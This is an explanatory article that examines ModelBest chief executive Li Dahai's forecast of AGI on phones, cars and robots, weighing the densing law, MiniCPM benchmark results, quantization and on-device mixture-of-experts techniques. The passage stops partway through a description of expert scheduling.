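# Li Dahai's case that AGI will run on phones, cars and robots, and the MiniCPM models behind it

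## Who Li Dahai is and what he claims about AGI on devices

Li Dahai (李大海) is the chief executive of ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that makes AI models small enough to run on a phone, a PC, a car or a robot without a data centre. In July 2026 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, would run on such devices within three to five years. He and his co-founders also argue that AGI will eventually run mainly on devices. They cite their MiniCPM models as evidence that this is possible.

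Li has been ModelBest's chief executive since 2023. Before ModelBest, he was a partner and chief technology officer at Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. According to KrASIA, which publishes English versions of articles from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, ModelBest was founded in August 2022 and incubated by Tsinghua University's Natural Language Processing Lab. Two colleagues often appear beside Li in the press, and their remarks are easy to mistake for his. Liu Zhiyuan, the chief scientist, is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua. Zeng Guoyang, the chief technology officer, was an engineering lead on CPM-1, an early Chinese large language model, at twenty-two.

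ModelBest's founders started OpenBMB, an open-source community for large models, before they set up the company, according to *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (*Beijing Youth Daily*, 北京青年报, 2026). At first ModelBest pursued larger models, like other developers. It turned to models for consumer devices in the second half of 2023. According to KrASIA, most developers then treated that work as a side branch concerned mainly with compression.

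Investors have since backed the choice. KrASIA, citing the investment news site PEdaily, reports that ModelBest raised more than RMB 5 billion (about US$738 million) in the first half of 2026, at a valuation above RMB 20 billion (about US$3 billion). *Edge AI becomes China's next battleground as ModelBest tops US$2.8 billion valuation* (Yu, 2026) gives a consistent valuation. Li's forecasts about on-device AI are therefore also forecasts about his company's market.

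### Parameters, tokens and where a model runs

A language model calculates its output using numbers called parameters, which training sets. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "2B" model has two billion. The model takes in text as tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. An ordinary model uses every parameter to calculate each token, so all of them must be in fast memory. At the common two bytes per parameter, a 2B model needs about 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold, while a model with 1.7 trillion parameters would need about 3,400 gigabytes.

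A model's size therefore determines where it can run. A cloud model runs in a data centre, and the user's device only sends the request over a network and shows the reply. An on-device model, or edge model (端侧模型 in Chinese), runs entirely on the user's phone, PC, car or robot. It keeps working when the connection drops, but it is limited to the device's memory, power and cooling.

The MiniCPM models are also open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them, which isn't possible with a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. For instance, OpenBMB offers *MiniCPM5-2B*, a model with 2 billion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

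The MiniCPM family began in February 2024 and now covers text, images and speech. By August 2026 the founders counted more than 50 million downloads. Its Chinese nickname is 小钢炮, "little steel cannon", meaning something small but powerful, and ModelBest's website has a similar English slogan, "Small size, super power". The technology outlet Jiqizhixin still used the nickname for a 2B model in September 2026, in 机器之心's *端侧模型太夯了！面壁智能开源2B「小钢炮」，通用Agent杀到端侧* (2026). The newest model, released on 4 December 2026, reached gold-medal level in tests on the International and Chinese Mathematical Olympiads, according to AI信息Gap's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸* (2026).

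### How the claim grew

Li's remarks at the launch of the first MiniCPM model on 1 February 2024, as reported in *ModelBest launches new AI large model* (Cheng, 2024), concerned benchmarks and cost rather than AGI. He said the 2B model came very close on general benchmarks to Mistral-7B, which is more than three times its size, and did better in Chinese, mathematics and coding. Cheng compares its 2 billion parameters with 1.7 trillion for GPT-4, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. Li also said that compressing a model greatly reduces the cost of running it, and he expected that cost to fall further on phones as such models spread.

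In slides from later in 2024, Miao Junwei of OpenBMB recalls that the company publicly pledged at the launch to have a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, running on a device by the end of the year. Miao counts the pledge as met almost four months early, with the 4B MiniCPM 3.0. AGI appears in the slides only as a distant prospect that live video understanding might lead to.

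In an interview at the Beijing motor show in April 2026, Li said that cloud models will end up handling the logical and digital world, and on-device models the physical one (Li Wenyao 李文瑶, 2026, *“领先海外两年”,中国端侧大模型能否靠汽车出海“反向输出”?*, on the news site Huanqiu). He argued that a machine needs intelligence on board if it has to sense the world, interact with it and change it, and that a car needs this more than most machines because it must react at once, protect its passengers' privacy and work without a signal. He thought small models were becoming good enough for the job because of the densing law, a finding by ModelBest and Tsinghua that the number of parameters the best open models need for the same performance halves about every 3.5 months.

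In the same interview, though, Li compared the car's own model to the cerebellum, which handles fast reactions, and the cloud to the brain, which does the deep thinking. He said neither replaces the other. This comparison fits poorly with the idea of general intelligence on the device, because a cerebellum isn't generally intelligent. ModelBest's examples don't match the comparison well either. The company wants the car's model to handle perception, private data and the vehicle's controls, and the cloud to handle complex but less urgent work. But its examples of cloud work are finding restaurants and checking the weather and traffic, which hardly require deep thinking.

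In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Li told Huang Hai (黄海, 2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, that he expected on-device AGI in three to five years, later than AGI in the cloud. He said that devices have limited computing power, bandwidth and capacity to shed heat, and that model developers need time to fit their work to each manufacturer's products and chips. He called the resulting delay an objective law. He compared the present state of AI to the mobile internet of 2012 and 2013, when the technology was moving fast but most industries had yet to absorb it.

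Yan Qiu (雁秋, 2026) gives a second account in *WAIC追问*, from a group interview at the same conference. Yan describes Li pointing out small print on a wall of the ModelBest office that reads "2030 AGI". Li said the cloud would get there sooner and devices would be one to two years behind. In Yan's paraphrase, Li says on-device AGI will definitely come within three to five years, while in Huang's he only expects it to.

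The two accounts are consistent. Three to five years from July 2026 is mid-2029 to mid-2031, a range that includes the 2030 on the wall. If devices lag the cloud by one to two years, Li's forecast also requires AGI to arrive in the cloud between mid-2027 and mid-2030, though he didn't say so. If AGI in data centres takes until 2035, he will be wrong about phones however well small models do. He told Huang why devices lag, but he doesn't explain in either account why the cloud should reach AGI on that schedule.

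Liu Zhiyuan had already made a broader forecast than Li Dahai's, covering every large model rather than only AGI. At a seminar during the April motor show, he said that over the next five to ten years, any large model people can train will run on device chips two years later, as reported by Li Wenyao (2026) in *面壁智能联合多方发布《智能座舱白皮书》*.

Li, Liu and the other co-founders then signed a letter to staff for the company's fourth anniversary in August 2026. Zhidongxi's (智东西) *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026) includes the full text. The letter is the fullest statement of the thesis, though because it is a joint letter, it is better evidence of the company's position than of Li's private view. The founders expect the densing law to hold for a long time yet, and to speed up as models help to improve models. They write that it will lead to a model that matches or exceeds human intelligence in the real world on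 less than 30 watts, which is about what they think a human brain uses. They give no date for this.

Thirty watts is a demanding target for a data-centre engineer, but it is still far too much power for a phone. A typical phone battery stores about 19 watt-hours, so a model drawing 30 watts would drain it in under forty minutes. A 30-watt target makes more sense for a car or a large robot.

The founders also write in the letter that computing has split into supercomputers, cloud computing and computing on devices, and that general intelligence must split in the same way, into superintelligence, cloud intelligence and on-device intelligence. They argue that devices must become the "main battlefield" (主战场) of the age of general intelligence because the world's devices together have more than ten times the computing power of the cloud.

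The founders give no source for that ratio, and even if it were right, it would prove less than they want. A billion phones have enormous combined computing power, but a person with a hard question can use only their own. A data centre can use many chips for a single request and then reuse them for the next customer. The ratio does support the more modest point that people have already bought the hardware for a great many small tasks.

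The device also has a larger role than it did in April. In the anniversary letter, Li's cerebellum becomes a "second brain" that grows up at its owner's side. Every physical device might house an agent like Jarvis, the AI butler in the *Iron Man* films, which senses, thinks and decides without its data ever leaving the device. The occasion may explain some of the grander language, but the two accounts differ on whether the device does the thinking itself or passes it on.

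### Three readings of "AGI on devices"

In both July accounts, Li says AGI will appear in the cloud before it reaches phones, cars and robots. His reasons (heat, computing power and the slow work of fitting models to chips) would apply to any very capable model.

It could also mean that AGI will reach devices after it reaches the cloud. This is the version Li predicts, and the one that can most clearly be proved wrong. It will be wrong if no device runs an AGI by mid-2031, and the part about the lag will be wrong if devices still don't run one two years after the cloud does.

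Or it could mean that most use of general intelligence will take place on devices, wherever it first appears. The "main battlefield" passage loosely supports this reading, but the founders don't say whether they mean where most of the use is, where companies compete hardest, or where the profits are. Their three tiers place superintelligence somewhere other than on devices, so they evidently don't expect the most capable systems to run on a phone. Li's April division makes the claim even harder to defend, because it assigns the digital world to the cloud, including programming, research and most office work. For most use to be on devices, the physical world would have to generate more of it than all of that work.

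Whether device or cloud models account for more AI use depends on whether one measures use in tokens or money. A model in a car that monitors the road and the passengers all day may process far more tokens than a cloud model that spends an hour on a contract, but the contract work is worth more to the person paying.

The forecast about timing could also be right and the forecast about use wrong, or the reverse. Phones in 2031 might be able to run a model as capable as a person while their owners keep using better models in the cloud. Or small models that fall well short of AGI might take over most everyday requests, so that most AI would run on devices even though general intelligence did not.

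Li does not define AGI in either July interview, and neither do the founders in their letter. They come closest when they describe the road to on-device AGI as building an "embodied brain" for devices, one that is versatile, can complete complex tasks by itself, and combines deciding, acting and learning on its own. This describes a highly capable robot, and it overlaps only partly with the usual idea of AGI as AI that can do most intellectual work. For example, a machine that could run a farm or inspect a mine unaided might satisfy the founders even if it couldn't draft a legal brief. Since Li names no test, two people could agree on what devices can do in 2031 and still disagree about whether his forecast came true.

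## Do small models keep catching up with large ones?

Li Dahai's case for AGI on devices depends heavily on the densing law, which ModelBest and Tsinghua researchers proposed in December 2024. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that the capability of the best open models, relative to their size, was growing exponentially. Two of the people who run ModelBest, Liu Zhiyuan and Zeng Guoyang, co-wrote the paper, so the main evidence for the company's strategy comes partly from the company itself.

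### How the law turns test scores into a size

Capability density compares a model with a family of reference models. Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters does as well on some tests as a reference model with 12 billion would. Its effective size is then 12 billion, and its density is 3. In general:

density = N̂(S) / N

Here N is the model's actual number of parameters, S is its test score, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get that score.

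Xiao and colleagues found N̂(S) in two steps. They trained six very small models, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, and measured each one's loss on the test questions. Loss is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. They fitted the results to this formula:

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants. Loss falls as the model gets bigger or the training text gets longer.

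Models this small mostly guess on hard tests, so the team couldn't use them to measure how loss relates to scores. For this second step, the team used well-trained MiniCPM-3 models with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens near the guessing level and near the maximum score. Running the two steps backwards converts a score into a loss, and the loss into a model size. That size depends on how much text the reference model trains on, so the team fixed the amount at 1 trillion tokens.

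They applied the method to 29 open models on five benchmarks, which covered knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH), mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). All 29 were base models, meaning models that haven't yet had training in following instructions. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The team then fitted a line to the densest models at each date:

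ln(ρmax) = A·t + B

ρmax is the highest density at time t, in days. A came out at about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / A, or 95 days. The 3.3 months in the paper's summary apparently comes from rounding A to 0.007. For the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, the team analysed 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. ModelBest still gives 3.3 months on its website.

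Measured on MMLU alone, density doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days after it. Xiao and colleagues credit more investment and more open models for the faster rate, and they expect the trend to last for a considerable time because investment will continue. But they also attribute much of the gain to more and better training text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. In their loss formula, more text shrinks only the second term. The first depends on model size, so a 2B model eventually gains almost nothing from extra text, and further progress has to come from better data or better methods.

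### From GPT-4o to a model with 1 billion parameters

In 2024 Li forecast that on-device models would reach GPT-4's level by the end of 2026. In June 2026 he told reporters that they already had, according to 网易's *对话面壁CEO李大海* (2026). He cited MiniCPM5-1B's score of 17.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests run by an independent firm. He said GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored only a few tenths of a point higher and has about 200 billion parameters, compared with MiniCPM5-1B's 1 billion.

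Artificial Analysis' figures support Li's scores. Its *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives MiniCPM5-1B 17.9, slightly more than Li quoted, and it scored the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 17.

The timing roughly fits too. Going from 200B to 1B parameters takes log₂(200) = 7.6 halvings, or about 27 months at 3.5 months each. The two models came out about 24 months apart, slightly less than the predicted gap.

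However, 200 billion is an outside estimate. OpenAI has never disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (May '24)*. A disputed rival estimate is 720 billion, which would mean 9.5 halvings, or 33 months under the law. At 100 billion, it would be 23 months. Each doubling of the estimate adds only 3.5 months, so the example roughly fits the law over a wide range of sizes, but it can't be used to determine whether the doubling time is 3.5 months or 2.5.

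It's also a loose test because the law describes the densest open base models, while GPT-4o is a closed, finished product whose density nobody outside OpenAI knows. If OpenAI used far more parameters than it needed, GPT-4o was an easier target for MiniCPM5-1B.

### What an equal score can hide

Two models can have the same index score but do well on different tests, because the score is an average. LLMBase's *MiniCPM5-1B (Reasoning)* and Design for Online's *OpenAI* reproduce Artificial Analysis's individual test results for close relatives of the two models Li compared. These are the version of MiniCPM5-1B that reasons step by step before answering, with an index score of 12.0, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with 18.6. Because their index scores differ, the pattern across tests matters more than the exact gaps.

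| Test | What it covers | MiniCPM5-1B (reasoning) | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 81.0% | 28.9% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 49.3% | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 27.8% | 52.1% |
| LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 3.7% | 35% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 4.4% | 33.1% |
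| Terminal-Bench Hard | Long tasks at a command line | 0.0% | 8.3% |

MiniCPM5-1B is far ahead of GPT-4o at customer service but far behind on long documents and scientific programming. Its GPQA score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone might reasonably choose it over GPT-4o for a help-desk tool, but not for checking long contracts.

MiniCPM5-1B also did well on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, by declining to answer most of the questions. It scored −1, while several rivals under 2B parameters scored between −83 and −89. Artificial Analysis credits it with honesty for this. An assistant that declines to answer is more reliable than one that makes things up, but MiniCPM5-1B still couldn't answer most of the questions.

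GPT-4o doesn't come out ahead on newer versions of the index either, though they include more long work tasks. Artificial Analysis now gives the May 2024 version of GPT-4o an estimated 7, and its *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives the reasoning version of MiniCPM5-1B a 9. The GPT-4o page doesn't identify its index version, so the two scores may not be comparable, but they give no reason to think Li's comparison unfairly favored his model overall.

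The larger MiniCPM5-2B is uneven in a similar way. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first among open models under 4B, but it answered only 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, half as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. It scored 9% on Terminal-Bench v2.1, where the Qwen model scored 29%, and 0% on CritPt, a test of hard physics problems. In OpenBMB's own results, it beats Qwen3.5-4B on average, 53.9 to 51.1, but loses on all five general-knowledge tests.

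Capability density also leaves out how much text a model generates. MiniCPM5-2B produced about 19,000 tokens per task on the index. At 15 tokens a second, which ModelBest's researchers consider a smooth speed, each task would take about 21 minutes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that later versions of the law should count calculations instead of parameters. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes another measure, intelligence per watt, which Stanford researchers helped develop, and compares it to a car's miles per gallon. For a battery-powered phone, either measure would be more informative than size alone.

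### Leaked tests, borrowed training and missing facts

Benchmark scores can rise because the training data contains the test questions or similar ones. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and left out models with instruction training partly to limit the problem. However, they note that many developers now mix similar material into earlier training as well, and they planned to move to newly written tests. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, a repost of an article favourable to the law, reports that the trend also fits MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU filtered for contamination, with an R² of 0.953 (1 would be a perfect fit). Leaked questions alone therefore probably don't explain the trend. But MMLU-CF is only one multiple-choice test, and a developer can train a model on similar questions without using the real ones.

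One pair of results for MiniCPM5-2B looks suspicious. It beats Qwen3.5-4B 46.4 to 33.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but loses 14.4 to 28.2 on SWE-bench Pro, a related test with harder bugs. Training too narrowly for the first test would produce this reversal, but so would a real weakness on harder bugs.

Private tests give better evidence, since developers can't train on them. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private tests in its index to 40% to prevent gaming. MiniCPM5-2B stayed first among models under 4B parameters, four points ahead of the next, but lost ground to larger models. It had beaten Qwen3.5-9B on the previous version, according to 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026), and the two tied at 15 on the new one. Other tests and weights changed at the same time, so the tie doesn't prove that the earlier lead came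 from gaming.

Small models may also owe some of their progress to large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. If small models depend on this, they can follow large models but never overtake them. ModelBest can partly answer this, because Xiao and colleagues found that compressing a large model by pruning or distillation usually lowers its density. Of the compressed models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, the teachers in the last stage of MiniCPM5 training are also OpenBMB's own. But in an earlier stage, OpenBMB trains the model on 400 billion tokens of example answers, many with worked reasoning. That is too much for people to have written by hand, so other models must have generated most of it, and OpenBMB doesn't name them in its description of the training.

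Facts are the hardest thing to fit into a small model. A model can learn one method that solves many equations, but it can't work out the year an obscure college opened, so it has to store the date. Researchers estimate that a model holds 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a 1B model could hold at most 250 to 500 megabytes, even if it used its parameters for nothing else.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li tested whether this limit shows up in practice. (Bojie Li is chief scientist of the startup Pine AI and is not Li Dahai.) He wrote a benchmark of 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 100 open models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would imply a rise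 of 0.0129 a month.

Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis and judged 9.4% of the questions ambiguous or incorrect. Their corrections greatly reduced his estimates of the size of closed models, including the 720 billion parameters that an early version of his paper gave for GPT-4o. The flat trend held in every check they made, but they reject his conclusion that it falsifies the densing law, which they think was never meant to cover the recall of facts. That reading is a little too generous to the law, because Xiao and colleagues chose MMLU specifically as a test of knowledge. Most likely, small models are catching up on reasoning and textbook knowledge, but hardly at all on obscure facts.

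A model can look up facts that its parameters don't contain. In OpenBMB's tests, MiniCPM5-2B scored 88.7 on GAIA, a set of search tasks, compared with 78.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. Search is a good remedy when a phone has a signal, but without one the assistant has only what its parameters and the phone's storage contain.

An outside measure of density has grown much more slowly than the law predicts. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tracked 99 models and found that "intelligence density", as it defines the term, roughly doubled in 2026 and rose about fifteenfold from 2023 to 2026. At 3.5 months per doubling, density should rise about elevenfold a year, or more than a thousandfold in three years. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. AIMultiple averages each year's models, while the law follows only the densest. AIMultiple also divides test scores directly by the resources a model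 uses, and a percentage score can't rise a thousandfold.

The BestHub article cites two results as independent confirmation of the law. Meta matched one of its 2025 models with less than a tenth of the training compute, and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that this length was doubling about every 89 days. Both results are signs of fast progress, but neither measures how many parameters a model needs.

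### Large models gain from the same advances

A company with a data centre can take the data and training methods that improve a 2B model and apply them to a model hundreds of times larger. Small models are therefore catching up with what large models could do some time ago, while the large models keep improving. The densing-law paper's clearest example of falling costs also comes from the cloud, where the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024.

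The current gap is wide. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B scored 23 on version 4.1.1 of the index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the leader in August 2026, scored 63.

A device could still reach AGI while trailing the best model, if AGI is a fixed level of ability. MiniCPM5-2B's score on GDPval-AA v2, a test that ranks models by comparing their output on real-world work tasks, shows how this could happen. It is close to the human level, which the scale sets at 1,000, but far below the best model's score. 智东西 reported that MiniCPM5-2B had 891 at its launch, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Claude Fable 5 at 1,818 in June. If the scale follows the usual Elo formula from chess, MiniCPM5-2B would win about one comparison in three against the human baseline and one in 200 against Claude.

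This helps Li's forecast about timing, which needs only the fixed level. It does much less for the founders' "main battlefield" claim.

The law also can't show that AGI will arrive anywhere, because it only describes how fast small models reach a performance that larger ones have already reached. Its formula fixes the reference models' training text at 1 trillion tokens, so their loss can't fall below a certain value however many parameters they have. A model with a lower loss than that has no effective size under the formula.

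### The two-year forecasts

In April, Liu allowed two years for any large model to reach device chips. At 3.5 months per doubling, that would be 6.9 doublings, or a 116-fold reduction in size. A model with 1 trillion parameters would shrink to about 8.6 billion, which takes up a little over 4 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and could fit on a good phone. A 10-trillion-parameter model would shrink to 86 billion, or about 43 gigabytes, which is too large for a good phone.

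His rule is therefore plausible for models up to a few trillion parameters, if the law holds. But he said "any" model, and cloud models may keep growing. Each tenfold increase in their size adds nearly a year to the wait. Better chips would shorten that wait a little. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power at a given price doubles every 2.1 years.

Yao Yuan (姚远), ModelBest's co-chief scientist, made a more specific forecast in November 2026. A reporter asked whether on-device models could reach the level of GPT-6 within two years, and he said ModelBest thought they could, the technology site IT168 reported. ModelBest had just put a 35B model on a phone. Multiplied by 116, that is about 4 trillion parameters. The densing law would therefore support his forecast if GPT-6 is no larger than that, which outsiders can only guess, and if the phone model is already among the densest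 of its size.

His own example suggests a longer wait than the two-year rule. He said that the 35B model had surpassed GPT-4V, OpenAI's flagship model for images in 2023, and that this took just under three years. An earlier phone model may have passed GPT-4V sooner.

Yao also argued that on-device models can improve from sources that cloud models lack: feedback from close contact with their users, and sounds and images that most people would never upload. That data could help a phone adapt to its owner. It is less clear how it would produce GPT-6-level general ability, because ModelBest wants private data to stay on the device, where it can't be used to train the next model for everyone. Developers can partly get around this by collecting only the changes each phone makes to its model, but Yao didn't say that ModelBest plans to do so.

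## How MiniCPM models fit on a phone, and what they can do

ModelBest has tried two ways of getting capable models onto phones. The first is to train small models to do more. The second, which it introduced in October 2026, is to run a model about twice the size of a phone's free memory by leaving most of the model in storage.

### A small model trained for longer

With the first MiniCPM model, in February 2024, ModelBest and Tsinghua wanted to show that a model with about 2 billion parameters could match models with 7 to 13 billion. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which Li Dahai co-wrote, describes the model's training and gives its size as 2.4 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers.

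Testing settings on a full-sized model is expensive, so the team tested them on tiny models first. They compare this to testing an aircraft design in a wind tunnel. One setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best rate stayed near 0.01 for models with 40 million to 500 million parameters, and the team found the same when they checked a model with 2.1 billion.

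They also changed how the learning rate falls during training. Developers usually lower it along a smooth curve, which works best if they fix the length of training beforehand. Hu and colleagues instead used a "warmup-stable-decay" schedule. The rate climbs quickly to its peak, stays there for most of the training, and drops at the end, when loss falls steeply. The last 10% of the training text was enough for this final stage, while 2.5% was too little. Because the middle stage has no fixed length, the team can go back to a copy of the model saved before the drop and continue training it on more text.

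With continued training, a model with 36 million parameters eventually matched one with 170 million. It needed about four times as much computing power to train, but only about a fifth as much to run. That is a good trade for a phone model, because the developer trains it once and many people run it.

In the team's own tests, the 2.4B model performed about as well as Mistral-7B and Llama-13B. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it took up 2 GB and ran at 18 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro. ModelBest's researchers consider 15 tokens a second smooth and anything below 8 sluggish.

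The company says it kept its GPT-3.5 pledge in September 2024 with MiniCPM 3.0. That claim also rests on its own tests, in which the model outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Images, speech and long documents

The MiniCPM-V models take images as well as text. ModelBest's best-known early claim for them is that MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an 8B model from May 2024, beat GPT-4V on the average of 11 benchmarks. Yao Yuan and colleagues therefore called their report on the series *A GPT-4V Level MLLM on Your Phone*. (An MLLM is a language model that also handles images or sound.) In 2025 OpenBMB made a similar claim about GPT-4o. Its *MiniCPM-V 4.5* gives the 8B model of that name an average of 77.0 on eight benchmarks, higher than GPT-4o's. These benchmarks mostly consist of questions about pictures, so neither result shows that a phone model matched OpenAI's models on other tasks.

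Images take a lot of a phone's computing power to process because the model turns each one into many tokens. MiniCPM-V models therefore compress them. One method compresses six consecutive video frames into 64 tokens, a 96-fold reduction, according to 网易's *两年内把GPT-6的智能装进手机！我们已经抵达端侧智能的「撞线前夜」* (2026). The newest versions compress images earlier, inside the part of the model that first processes them, which cuts the calculations there by 55.8%. Developers can choose fourfold or sixteenfold compression. Fourfold keeps more detail, which would help with small print on a receipt.

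MiniCPM-V 4.6, a 1.3B model, runs fast on recent phones. In *MiniCPM-V-4.6-CoreAI*, an outside adaptation of the model for Apple devices, mlboydaisuke reports about 51.5 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro. According to IT168, ModelBest researcher Cai Tianchi (蔡天驰) said the model runs at 15 tokens a second on phones costing a few hundred yuan.

MiniCPM-o 4.5, a 9B model from early 2026, can see, hear and speak at the same time, whereas most voice assistants wait for the user to finish before they answer. It does this by dividing incoming sound, incoming video and its own speech into short slices of time and processing them in turn. It can also speak without a prompt, for instance when something changes in view. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need at least 4.5 GB of memory, more than half of what a 12 GB phone has available.

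Long documents also slow a model down, because an ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, and there may be 100,000 of them. MiniCPM4, an 8B model from June 2025, uses sparse attention, which compares each new token only with the most relevant blocks of earlier text. At a length of 128,000 tokens, those blocks make up less than 5% of the text. ModelBest reported that MiniCPM4 generated text about seven times as fast as Qwen3-8B on long inputs, but the test ran on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots that can draw far more power than a phone.

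### MiniCPM5-2B as an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-2B in September 2026 to show that a model small enough for almost any phone could work as an agent.

OpenBMB first used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train 16 specialist versions of the model, five of them for agent tasks. It then merged their skills into one model by having that model write answers and moving its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. OpenBMB says the two steps together added about 7 points on agent tests and 11 on reasoning and general tests.

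MiniCPM5-2B beats the larger Qwen3.5-4B on 11 of the 13 tool and agent tests in OpenBMB's results. However, Artificial Analysis ran only some of them. This selection includes all three for which it supplied MiniCPM5-2B's score:

| Test | What it covers | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service at a bank | 20.8 | 6.8 | Artificial Analysis |
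| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Tasks at a command line | 8.6 | 25.8 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Real-world work tasks | 19.6 | 11.7 | Artificial Analysis (MiniCPM), OpenBMB (Qwen) |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service at a phone company | 97.1 | 92.1 | OpenBMB (MiniCPM), Artificial Analysis (Qwen) |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software tools correctly | 66.6 | 56.8 | OpenBMB |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Hard web searches in Chinese | 43.5 | 39.6 | OpenBMB |

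Only the first two rows are clean outside comparisons, and each model wins one. In the next two rows, differences in the testers' setups could explain part of the gap.

The scores also vary a lot with the difficulty of the job. MiniCPM5-2B solves nearly all the telecom cases but only a fifth of the banking ones. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* reasonably advises companies to test it on their own code before relying on it for programming.

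### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. To go from 16 bits per parameter to four, software rounds each parameter from one of 65,536 possible values to the nearest of only 16, and usually stores a scaling factor for each group of parameters. This shrinks MiniCPM5-2B, which has about 2.5 billion parameters in total, from 5 GB to roughly 1.3 GB. The small rounding errors usually make the model slightly less accurate.

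The most extreme version ModelBest uses allows only three values: −1, 0 and 1. Choosing among three values takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. Using only these values also makes the arithmetic easier, because the chip can add, subtract or skip a number instead of multiplying. In June 2026 Li told reporters that, as far as he knew, 1.58 bits was probably the limit of compression, according to 网易.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely would seriously damage it. A team led by Li Yuxuan (李宇轩), ModelBest's head of AI infrastructure, therefore includes the rounding in training from the first step, so that the model learns parameters that still work when rounded to −1, 0 or 1. He said this slows training on Huawei's chips by no more than 5%.

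ModelBest reports a sixfold memory saving for BitCPM-CANN, the version it trained on those chips. In theory, going from 16 bits to 1.58 should save about tenfold. The actual saving is probably smaller because some parts of such a model stay at higher precision, and three-valued numbers are often stored in two bits for convenience.

Li's limit may already be out of date. In July 2026 the American startup PrismML said it had compressed a 27B Qwen3.6 model from 54 GB to under 4 GB and run it on an iPhone 17 Pro, according to 财联社's *苹果很感兴趣！美初创公司将阿里270亿参数量模型压进iphone* (2026). That is less than 1.2 bits per parameter. PrismML says the compression doesn't hurt performance, which would be remarkable if outside tests confirmed it, since even ordinary 4-bit rounding tends to reduce performance somewhat.

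### Running a 35B model in 3 GB of memory

ModelBest released MiniCPM-V 4.7 on 13 October 2026, in a 1B version for cheap phones and a 35B version called 35B-A3B. The larger version is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. "A3B" means that only about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. Yan Qiu (2026), in *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步*, compares the model to a company with 350 staff that calls in three people to answer each question.

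The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts. At 4 bits each, 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB. Yao puts it at about 15 GB, which implies an average of around 3.4 bits per parameter. This is plausible because ModelBest stores different layers at different precisions. A phone with 12 GB of memory has at most about 8 GB available for a model, and less if other apps are open.

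Phones have much more flash storage than memory, often 256 GB or more. The simplest solution is to keep the experts in flash and copy each one into memory when the router asks for it. But flash is slow, and on an iPhone 17 Pro Max this produced only 3 tokens a second. ModelBest's improvement, which it calls Lookahead Expert Scheduling (LES), starts the copying earlier:

1. The phone keeps in memory the parameters that every token uses, the experts now at work and the stored record of the conversation.
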